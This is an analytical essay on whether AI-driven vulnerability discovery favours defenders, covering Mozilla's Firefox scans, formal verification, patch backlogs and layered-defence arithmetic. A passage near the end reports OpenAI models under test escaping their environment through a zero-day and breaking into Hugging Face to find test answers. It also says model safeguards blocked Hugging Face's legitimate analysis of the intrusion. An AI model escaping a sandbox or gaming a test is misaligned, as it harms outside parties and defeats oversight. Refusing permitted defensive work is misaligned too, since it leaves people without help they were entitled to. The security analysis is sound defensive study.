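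According to Mozilla, Mythos Preview can find every category of vulnerability that human experts can. If so, defenders could cheaply find the flaws that take attackers months of expert work to find. Mozilla also reports that the model had found nothing an elite human researcher could not have found. It takes this as a sign that better models will not uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability, because people designed Firefox in modules that other people could understand. The number of flaws is finite, and Mozilla expects defenders will be able to find them all.

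This is a claim that Firefox can reach defensive saturation, the state in which the scaling model favors defenders. In a short post a few days after Mozilla's announcement, the security writer Bruce Schneier agreed, provided that defenders can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly (Schneier 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*).

Mozilla is right that the number of flaws is finite, but as in the scaling model, the advantage depends on what share of them defenders can find and how quickly new ones arrive. The comparison with human experts is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Mozilla can compare only the flaws that people and models have found, not the ones both have missed. A future model might find many of those, even if none is a new kind of flaw.

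Scans are also better at finding some kinds of flaws than others. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. A *logic bug* makes a program break the rules its developers intended, often without crashing, as when an online shop refunds the same order twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find them, of which the simplest worked best. Models can therefore look for logic bugs too, but a defender who has found nearly all the memory errors in a program may have found a much smaller share of its logic bugs.

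### Whether Firefox is running out of flaws

If scans are reducing the number of undiscovered flaws, they should eventually find fewer. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all the old bugs but was pleased with the trend. Its later releases still contained many fixes. A Firefox update at the end of September fixed 76 vulnerabilities (Antipov, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, 2026). Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167, of which Mozilla rated 108 as high severity (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026).

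Comparing those 167 with the 316 or more in Firefox 150 does not show whether the pool of flaws is shrinking, because Mozilla changed two things in between. It now lists separately many flaws that it used to group together, so a count of entries no longer means what it did in April. It also adopted a faster release schedule in September, so each release covers less time. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that counts of published entries are not a reliable measure of security.

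*AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reported that Firefox's engineers spent 27 percent of their effort on fixing security flaws in November 2026, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. Google fixed a record 429 flaws in its Chrome browser in June. Neither figure suggests that flaws are running out, but fewer may still remain, because the models were improving and more people were searching, which could increase the number found even as the total shrank. Rescorla's data from 2003 were ambiguous for the same reason.

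Mozilla could test the idea more directly by searching the same body of old code twice, several months apart, with the same model and budget. If repairs had removed most of the flaws that model can find, the second search would find far fewer. Other models might still find more, however. Mythos Preview found its 271 flaws in a browser that Opus 4.6 had already scanned, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has since found 81 more.

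Those 81 flaws show that Mozilla's earlier scans had missed some in Firefox, but they show little about how far the two models' findings overlap. Mozilla had fixed the 271 in April, so a search of the current browser could not find them again. To measure the overlap, researchers would have to give both models the same earlier version. They could then estimate the total number of flaws as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one model finds 200 flaws and the other finds 100, with 50 in common. The second model has found a quarter of the first model's flaws. If it has also found a quarter of all flaws, there are 400 altogether, including 150 that neither model has found.

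An estimate of the remaining flaws based on the overlap between models' findings would probably be too low, because flaws that are easy for one model to find tend to be easy for another, as they were in Simecek and colleagues' test of small models. The estimate is most likely to leave out the flaws that every model misses, which an attacker with a better model would find first. A defender therefore has to scan old code again whenever a substantially stronger model appears, ideally before attackers have access to it.

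### Whether AI-written code adds flaws faster

The number of flaws will also grow if AI-written code adds them faster than audits remove them. Mozilla conceded a version of this risk in a footnote, saying that AI could make programs too complicated for people to understand, so that flaws become harder to find at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. It called human comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain", especially in browsers and operating systems.

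Checks before release can offset a greater volume of code. If developers release ten times as much code with twice as many flaws per line, the checks must catch 95 percent of the new flaws just to keep the number of flaws released at its old level. A large improvement in scanning could achieve that. Greater complexity is worse for defenders because it makes scanning less effective. Mozilla expects defenders to find every flaw because people can reason about Firefox one module at a time. That expectation would be much less justified for a program whose parts depend on one another in ways that nobody has worked out.

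Mozilla does not estimate how many flaws AI adds per line of code or how quickly audits remove them, so it is unclear which happens faster. Much will depend on how companies use the time that AI saves. The same model that writes a new feature can scan it, simplify it and write tests for it, all of which now take much less work. A company that uses all of that time to add features will give attackers more flaws to look for.

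### Removing a whole class of flaws at once

Defenders can avoid some of this race by making a whole class of flaws impossible, including undiscovered ones. Mozilla did this a few years ago, after researchers reported several ways of escaping from the *sandbox*, the restricted process in which Firefox runs each website. These attacks tampered with the templates JavaScript uses to build objects. Mozilla changed the browser so that nobody could alter those templates, rather than fixing each case. When its engineers read the records of the AI scans in 2026, they saw that the models had tried this kind of escape many times and the change had stopped them.

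Memory errors are the most important class of flaw. In the languages C and C++, a programmer has to make sure that the program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it and never uses memory it has already given up. A single mistake can let an attacker overwrite the program's data and take control. Rust, a newer language, has rules that prevent such mistakes, and its compiler rejects ordinary code that breaks them. Programmers call a language with this kind of protection *memory-safe*.

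Mozilla helped to develop Rust and uses it in Firefox, but says it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++. It also says that Rust prevents only certain classes of vulnerabilities, though very common ones. For example, a flaw that makes a shop's software refund an order twice could occur just as easily in Rust. AI may make rewriting cheaper, and Anthropic lists rebuilding old programs in memory-safe languages among the defensive uses of Mythos Preview.

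Even memory-safe languages need exceptions, because software that controls hardware has to handle raw memory addresses. Rust allows this in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler no longer enforces all of its rules. Mythos Preview found a memory error in one such section of a virtual machine monitor, the software that lets a cloud company run several customers' systems on one computer and keeps them apart. A malicious customer could have used the flaw to write into the host machine's memory and could easily have crashed the machine, but the model did not manage to build an exploit that took control of it. Confining the danger to marked sections still helps defenders a lot, because they can concentrate their search for memory errors there.

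The compiler could also contain a mistake and accept a program that it should reject. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that researchers have proved that Rust's rules guarantee memory safety, but not that the compiler applies the rules correctly. *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) addresses part of this gap. The researchers wrote their own version of the borrow checker, the part of the compiler that tracks which code may use which memory. They proved on paper, in about 100 pages, that their version was correct, and had GPT-6 Astra turn the argument into a proof that a computer could check. Rust programmers still use the original borrow checker, but the researchers' version can help test it.

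### Proving that a flaw is absent

*Formal verification* means giving a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property. Someone first writes a *specification*, an exact statement of the property, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory". They also need a mathematical model of the machine that runs the program. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program has the property on that machine, and a small piece of software called a proof checker verifies every step. An AI that often writes invalid proofs can still be useful, because the checker will reject them.

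Testing cannot give the same assurance as a proof. Even if a fuzzer tries a billion inputs without a crash, the next input could still cause one, whereas a proof can cover every input. A proof also remains valid when someone builds a stronger model, while a stronger model might find flaws that a scan by Mythos Preview missed. If a program provably cannot make a certain error, no attacker can find that error in it with any tool, so defenders have reached defensive saturation within the limits of the proof.

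Proving software correct took a lot of work. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness they proved, needed about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Few software companies could put that much work into a program they planned to change the next month.

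In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published proofs written by Claude for 123 open-source libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random inputs into a library, so the researchers converted these automatically into formal statements instead of inventing a specification for every library. A fuzz test checks that a library does not crash on the inputs it tries, but Claude had to prove that the library would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes.

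OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or around 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. No person could read them all, but the checker verifies them, so nobody has to. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured text files.

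The comparison with seL4 is impressive but not quite fair to seL4, whose developers proved a much stronger property. They proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which implies that it has no buffer overflows, memory leaks or several other common errors. For most of the 123 libraries, Claude proved only that certain tests cannot make them crash. This still helps defenders, because attackers cannot exploit a memory error that never occurs, even if the library has other flaws. The project also included at least one more ambitious proof, that the Linux kernel's version of a common compression method follows the published standard.

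Attackers benefit less from tools for proving programs safe than from scanning. An attacker could try to prove a program safe and find a flaw where the proof fails, but a finished proof helps an attacker only as a guide to where not to look.

### What a proof leaves open

Developers can prove that a program has a certain property and still leave it insecure, because they proved the wrong property. For example, a program proved never to crash could still send every user's password to a stranger. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with these decisions, but researchers who use AI for proofs have divided the work in the same way. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification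 of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, describe a project on part of liblzma, a compression library, in which AI agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions while people kept control of the specifications.

A proof can also be about something slightly different from the program people run. Category Labs, which is verifying the Monad blockchain's software, reports that a proof about a design can miss flaws when the code departs from that design. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving properties of the compiled instructions, so they also did not have to trust the compiler. But those instructions were for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors.

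Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder x86 can be. The security companies Zellic and V12 had to reason about a standard routine that compares two pieces of text. It takes 14 instructions in the simple library that Anthropic and Theorem used, but 316 in the version for Zellic's processor in the library that most Linux systems use. Programmers have heavily optimized that version for speed. The companies still published a proof covering a complete run of an x86 program about six weeks after starting the project. The proof assumes a specific processor and no outside interference with the program, and it allows for the program to crash during startup.

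The 64-megabyte limit on input size leaves a gap in the proofs, though a developer could close it by making the program refuse larger files. Many libraries count the bytes of their input in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion. A flaw that appears only when this happens might need a file of more than four gigabytes, far above the limit, so the proof would not exclude it. The proofs also cover only 239 specific ways into the 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program that uses a library in some other way may reach code that no proof covers.

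Verified code also depends on software that nobody has verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, another compression library, and finding a memory error. The error was outside the proof because it was in the runtime for the Lean language, the supporting software that runs Lean programs. A proof also assumes that the processor behaves as the mathematical model says, and an attacker who finds a fault in the chip can break that assumption without finding any mistake in the proof.

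Even with these gaps, proofs leave attackers fewer places to look and defenders fewer places to check. Thousands of projects can share one proof checker, so it is practical for experts to examine it very carefully. But a proof about a compiled program covers only that version, so developers have to prove the code again whenever they change it. AI may make this routine, but users who keep running an older version get no protection from a proof about the new one.

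## Getting fixes onto the systems that need them

A patch protects only the computers that have installed it. First, someone has to report the flaw, and the program's developers have to confirm it, fix it and release a new version. Then every organization that uses the program has to test and install that version. AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than any of these later steps, so known flaws are piling up.

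Anthropic said in April 2026 that developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. It has since kept a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, includes an early version of that count. The table compares it with the version Anthropic (2026) published in November.

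| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Developers had patched 12 percent of the reported flaws by November, up from 6 percent in May, but still under 2 percent of all the candidates. The true number of patches may be somewhat higher, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. It may also be lower, because *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's list of individual findings, 15 more than in September.

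### Checking reports and writing patches

Most of the candidates are stuck at the first step, *triage*, in which someone decides whether a reported flaw is real and how urgent it is. By November, outside security firms had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94 percent of those. The firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the developers. Anthropic says this human review sets the pace of the whole process. The next step, writing patches, is also backed up. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs of reports forced the cURL project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, and HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programs, to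 close such programs.

In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a free scanning service that sends them findings without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company could not check findings as fast as its models produced them. By early November, the cURL developers had published their verdicts on 25 of the service's reports, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rating the other six as minor. These results are not directly comparable to the 94 percent success rate, because the outside firms count a bug as valid even if the developers see no need to fix it. Whether a bug is a security problem depends on how people use the program, which its developers usually know best. The service saves Anthropic's reviewers time partly by shifting the work of checking findings to the developers.

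AI helps more with writing patches than with installing them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested patch writing in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws planted in open-source programs. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. A patch counted if it removed the flaw and the program still passed its tests. The contest showed that AI can do much of the repair work without human help, but it did not test installing patches on systems in use, such as a hospital server that doctors rely on.

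Companies that repair their own code can already move quickly. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning and patching product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source developers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Anthropic says businesses were faster largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source volunteers had to go through a formal disclosure process.

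A finished patch may also have to pass through several companies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encrypted connections. The fix was simple, and people who ran ordinary web servers could install it quickly. But OpenSSL was also inside industrial control systems and network equipment, whose owners had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to obtain the repaired library, rebuild its own software and test it. Owners whose manufacturer had gone out of business never received the fix.

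### How a patch helps attackers

A patch has to change the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the flaw was. For example, if the new version rejects names longer than 64 characters, an attacker can guess that a longer name will trigger the flaw on a computer that still runs the old version. This also works for closed-source programs, because an attacker can compare the compiled versions. In open-source projects, the change may be visible before the developers release it to users.

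Turning that clue into an exploit used to take enough skill and time to give users some protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes a researcher who asked GPT-4 to study the patches for a flaw in a remote-login library and got a working attack. One of the paper's authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the programs' change histories. Both models are now far behind the best. A patch can also lead attackers to similar flaws in nearby code. In 2025, days after Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, Chinese state hackers began exploiting a related flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed.

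Google's threat researchers estimate that the first attacks on a vulnerability came, on average, 63 days after its patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Installing patches faster cannot prevent attacks that begin before a patch exists, but it can limit how long they continue.

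A few flaws that attackers used long before the patch can pull an average like this below zero, even if attackers used most of the others only later. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 23 percent of the flaws newly listed as exploited showed signs of attack on or before the day they were published, down from 29 percent in 2025. For the other 77 percent, the first evidence came later, so many users probably had a chance to patch in time. But they have less time than before, as the median delay between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days to 80.

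The damage depends largely on how many machines are still unpatched when the exploit is ready. Suppose that every ten days, organizations patch half of the machines that remain vulnerable. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, one machine in eight will still be vulnerable. If AI cuts that to one day, 93 percent will be, even though defenders are working as fast as before. Now suppose that defenders also speed up and patch half of the remaining machines every hour. After a day, fewer than one in ten million would be left. Real networks would do worse because some machines never get patched, but the example shows that defenders can outpace attackers even though the patch gives attackers a clue.

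Faster attackers also make it harder to decide how long to keep a flaw secret. Researchers commonly give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports the company makes in January 2027. Anthropic reasoned that when one model can find a flaw, someone else is increasingly likely to find it too. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 of its own findings as duplicates by November, which supports this reasoning. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45, because withholding them protects users less if an attacker's model can work them out from the patch.

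### How long installation takes

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and the best data on installing fixes cover the flaws on that list. According to CyberScoop, a study of more than 13,000 organizations by the telecommunications company Verizon found that they fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CISA now recommends installing patches within three days in the most dangerous cases.

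Organizations fell behind because they had more to fix, not because they were doing less. Qualys, which sells vulnerability management software, supplied part of Verizon's data. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports Qualys's count of individual cases, where a case is one listed flaw on one system. The median time from detecting a case to closing it held steady at 9 days. This is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because an organization has not fully fixed a flaw until it has dealt with its slowest machine. But the number of cases grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35 percent of cases were still open in 2025, compared with 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent had no prospect of being closed soon by the methods organizations were using.

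Verizon's report suggests that these data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on what any process can achieve while people have to sort, schedule and approve each change. Abbasi concludes that more staff will not close the gap and that organizations need automatic repair, a conclusion that suits Qualys's commercial interests. But the figures imply that organizations closed about 38 million cases within four weeks in the first year and about 343 million in 2025, so they do not show a fixed limit. Some of that growth may come from Qualys watching more machines, or from single updates that fix many flaws. Still, organizations closed nine times as many cases with methods that depended heavily on people, so it is too early to say what they could do with mature AI tools.

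### Why organizations patch late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls the organizations that lag furthest behind *trailing-edge organizations*. They run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. A UK government survey found that only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

One of the paper's examples is Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records. In March 2017, the developers of Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The US government warned Equifax, which circulated the warning and patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, went unnoticed until the end of July and took the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax's patching policy relied on employees to know what software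 each application used. An audit years earlier had recommended a proper inventory and automatic patching, but the company had not finished either.

The WannaCry attack of the same year was similar but larger. Microsoft had released the necessary patch two months earlier, but the malware still spread to hundreds of thousands of Windows computers, locked their files and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

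This kind of neglect can make financial sense. Breaking into a company used to take skilled people, and there were far fewer of them than vulnerable companies, so most companies with poor security never suffered a serious attack. When one did, its customers bore much of the cost. AI makes each attack cheaper, so the shortage of skilled attackers no longer protects these companies. According to the paper, many are likely to invest in security only after they have suffered damage, when they will all be trying to hire the same scarce experts for repairs that can take years.

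A further argument, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applies even to well-run organizations. Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, made it in a September 2026 blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, which Martin (2026) describes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* for the security news site The Record. Chismon starts from a maxim by the software security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems always political. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malicious software reports back. It can keep trying until then, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI often has no such signal. It also has to work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff and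 do the same damage as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, so defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can.

This describes the present well, but the argument fits patching less well than it fits most defensive work. An organization can test a patch by checking that the known exploit no longer works and that its own services still do. Those tests are never complete, but AI can write and run many more of them than a small IT department can. A mistake also does less harm when it is easy to undo. An organization can install a patch on a few machines first, watch them for an hour and restore the old version if something breaks. Chismon's post lists reversibility among the factors for judging whether to automate an action, and the NCSC is building AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in government networks. Chismon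 calls the safety of such systems an unsolved problem that will take time and research, which sounds more like a temporary barrier than a permanent one.

### Devices that cannot take an update

Some equipment will stay vulnerable however good the tools for writing patches become. Its manufacturer may have closed or stopped supporting it, or it may have no way to receive new software or too little memory to run it. Other equipment can be updated, but not quickly. An operator may be able to restart a factory controller only during planned annual maintenance, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner. Anthropic's new disclosure policy makes an exception for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, because 30 or 45 days may not be enough. It makes another for flaws in a technical standard, which may require changes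 to every product that follows it.

Attackers prefer equipment that its owners cannot monitor closely. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), espionage groups deliberately target routers and companies' remote-access devices, which usually cannot run standard tools for detecting intruders. An old router may therefore give them access for years.

The only complete remedy is to replace such devices. AI can help an organization find them, and it may reduce the cost of writing new software for those that can accept it. It can do much less to lower the price of a scanner or shorten the time needed to rebuild a control room. This equipment often stays in service for decades, so replacing it will probably be the last part of the transition to finish.

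### Taking the work away from the user

The most effective way to speed up installation has been to stop relying on the user. Browsers and phones now download most updates by themselves. A cloud provider can patch a program once for all of its customers, who may never learn of the flaw. A small clinic that keeps its records with a competent provider benefits from a security team it could never afford. But this concentrates the risk, since one mistake by the provider, or one successful attack on it, can affect thousands of clinics. Many organizations also run software written only for them, which no provider can simply take over.

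AI might automate patching for that software, as automatic updates did for browsers. It could keep an inventory, find forgotten servers that need a patch, then test the patch and install it. Keeping such an inventory would probably have revealed Equifax's old application. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns that connecting such tools would be slow and expensive because every company's systems are different. That objection was fair in 2025 but is weaker now that AI agents can carry out long software projects. A company still has to give the agents access and accept responsibility for what they do.

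Defenders can also reduce the number of patches they need by removing or switching off features that nobody uses, since flaws in those features then need no urgent repair. In October 2026, Anthropic had Claude look for such opportunities in 25 open-source projects, and it flagged 493 issues. Flake responded that reducing the attack surface is "the one thing that reliably works" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). His view is telling because he also wrote the maxim about political problems. Someone still has to agree to give up the feature, but only once, whereas patches need attention every month.

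### Whether the delay has led to more attacks

If slow patching gave attackers a large advantage, the surge in newly discovered flaws should have led to many more attacks. Martin observed in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. Other data mostly support this. Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, found evidence of real attacks on only 14 of 1,061 published flaws discovered with AI tools. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Garrity took this as a sign that advanced models were so far more likely to help defenders. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reported that disclosures of serious flaws had doubled in a year, while the number of newly exploited flaws had grown by as much as 40 percent, which is still a considerable rise.

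These figures are encouraging, but they cover a period when defenders had unusual advantages. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and kept the details of most of its findings secret, so attackers had little chance to use them. Attackers also do not announce the flaws they find with AI, so those flaws are unlikely to be among the 1,061. A better test will come when attackers can freely use models as good as Mythos Preview and developers publish thousands of patches for them to study.

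For most software, the delay in installing fixes looks temporary, though it will be long. Its main causes are too few people to check reports, incomplete inventories, manual testing, and managers who have faced no consequences for neglect. Better tools can reduce the first three, and more frequent attacks or stricter laws would give managers a reason to act. Browsers and cloud services already get patches to millions of users within days, without users having to be more careful. The organizations slowest to update could easily take ten years or more to catch up, and they may suffer most of the damage in the meantime.

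A permanent advantage for attackers is more plausible where systems cannot stop for an update and have no spare copy to test it on, as with some power station equipment. If attackers can build an exploit within minutes of seeing a patch, and the operator needs a week to be sure the patch is safe, better tools on both sides may never close that gap. The operator would have to keep attackers from reaching the flaw.

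## Layered defenses and break-ins that need no software flaw

A thief who has an employee's password can log in to a company's network without exploiting a software flaw. The login software works as intended, so a perfect code audit and instant patches would not keep the thief out. They also would not stop someone who finds a database that a technician mistakenly exposed to the internet, or who persuades an employee to grant access.

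Break-ins that need no software flaw are at least as common as those that start with one. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, with data up to November 2025. Among breaches not caused by employees' own errors or misuse, 31 percent began with a vulnerability and 13 percent with stolen credentials, such as passwords. Another 16 percent began with phishing, in which a message lures someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious file, and 6 percent with pretexting, in which the attacker wins trust with an invented story. The 13 percent figure understates the role of stolen passwords, because intruders who get in some other way often use them to go further. Attackers misused credentials at some point in 39 percent of breaches, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

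Defenders can close many of these routes. AI can search for exposed databases and excessive permissions as well as flaws in code, and requiring a second proof of identity makes a stolen password useless on its own. But organizations are slow to make these fixes. Verizon found that outside suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrong permissions in their cloud accounts.

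The repairs also don't last as well as a patch. A new employee can choose a weak password tomorrow, and someone who saw through one fraudulent call may believe the next, especially if AI imitates a colleague's voice. Defensive saturation is therefore much less plausible for an organization's staff and settings than for a single program. A sensible organization assumes that some attackers will get past the first barrier and puts more barriers behind it.

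### How layers multiply

Security engineers call this *defense in depth*. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modeled how well it would hold up if AI let attackers make enormous numbers of attempts. Suppose that an attacker must get past n layers, that each layer fails with probability p, and that the attacker makes N attempts. If the layers and the attempts are all independent, then

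chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

The term p^n is the chance that a single attempt gets past every layer. Lohn's main example uses very weak layers, each failing 43 percent of the time (p = 0.43). The table shows the formula's results for several cases.

| Layers | Attempts | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 19% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | almost 100% |
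| 25 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% |

Each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by about 2.3, so fifteen extra layers more than make up for 200,000 times as many attempts. If every layer costs the same and every attempt costs the same, the defender's spending rises by a factor of 2.5 while the attacker's rises by a factor of 200,000. The defender could also keep ten layers and improve them until each failed only about 13 percent of the time, which would hold the risk to 0.1 percent against a million attempts.

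Real organizations would struggle to find 25 layers that are relevant to a given attack. Lohn's p includes cases in which a layer is irrelevant, such as a virus scanner when a thief logs in with a real password. Lohn also warns that layers can annoy users and slow their work. A hospital that requires 15 checks before a doctor can open a file may be secure but provide worse care.

In Lohn's model, AI also lets attackers make every attempt different, which most could not do in 2025. Worms and other automated attacks repeat the same method, so a defense that stops one copy usually stops them all. Verizon found that attackers were mostly using AI to produce malware with well-known methods, and that under 2.5 percent of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved rare methods. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so these findings are poor evidence of what attackers can do now.

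### Slowing attackers until someone notices

Layers of defense can protect a system even if an intruder can eventually get past every layer, as long as each one takes time. Suppose an intruder needs a day to get past each layer and defenders need a day, on average, to notice an intruder. The intruder then has a 37 percent chance of getting past one layer unnoticed, but only a 0.0045 percent chance of getting past ten. In Lohn's notation, the chance of getting past n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders and τ is the time needed to get past each layer.

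If AI makes both sides a thousand times faster, λτ stays the same, and so does each intruder's chance of getting through unnoticed. Attackers can make a thousand times as many attempts in the same period, but adding seven layers would offset that. Defenders fare much worse if only the attackers speed up. An intruder who is ten times faster gets past all ten layers unnoticed 37 percent of the time, and the defender would need 100 layers to restore the original odds.

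AI will not speed up every part of an attack. Lohn points out that stolen files move only as fast as the network allows, and that a phisher has to wait for a person to respond. Defenders can also slow some steps, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. Intruders often move slowly anyway, because sudden activity sets off alarms.

Detection is currently slow in the cases that go badly. Google Cloud reports that in the incidents its Mandiant investigators handled in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. These figures probably leave out many intrusions that defenders stopped within minutes without needing an investigation. But criminals can do a lot in 14 days. According to SecurityWeek, groups that break into networks and hand the access to other criminals did so a median of 22 seconds after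 breaking in during 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022.

A case from July 2026 was more encouraging. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment, partly through a zero-day, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, to find the answers to the test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, took the incident as a sign of how well such systems can combine many steps into one attack. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, instead emphasized that Hugging Face's own AI agents spotted the intruders almost at once, because the models were trying everything they could and took 17,600 actions in four days.

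Maschmeyer expects AI to favor defenders in the long run because it is good at recognizing patterns and bad at creativity and deception. The claim about pattern recognition is stronger than the one about creativity and deception. Finding an unknown flaw takes some creativity, and how models behave when trying to finish a test is a poor guide to how they would behave if an attacker told them to stay hidden. Hugging Face also lacked equal tools when it tried to analyze the intrusion. The safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work, so it had to use Chinese models instead.

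Attackers who learn from their failures are harder to stop. Suppose there are 15 layers and each takes about 20 attempts to beat. An attacker who has to start again after every failure would need around 30 billion billion attempts to get through. An attacker who remembers how to beat each layer would need only about 300, so the layers only give defenders time to detect the attack. Lohn supposes that each attempt has a 5 percent chance of exposing the attacker, and that defenders then repair every layer. With 100,000 such attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is under 5 percent, and doubling the number of layers reduces that chance to about 2 in 100 million.

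By the same arithmetic, if each attempt had only a 1 percent chance of exposing the attacker, each attacker would succeed about 6 percent of the time, and some of the 100,000 would almost certainly get in. Lohn's version is pessimistic because it leaves out that repairs prompted by one attacker would often stop others too, but it is also optimistic because it assumes that attackers do not share what they learn.

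### One weakness behind every layer

All these results depend on the layers failing independently. In practice, one administrator's account may be able to switch off every layer, or all of them may run on the same vulnerable operating system. Let c be the chance that such a shared weakness exists and that attackers find it. Adding this to Lohn's formula, which does not include it, gives

chance of at least one breach = c + (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p^n)^N)

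With 25 layers, a million attempts and a c of 1 percent, the chance of a breach is 1.07 percent, compared with 0.07 percent if c were zero. With 50 layers, the chance is still 1 percent. Past a certain point, a defender gains almost nothing from another layer of the same kind and should look for whatever the existing layers have in common.

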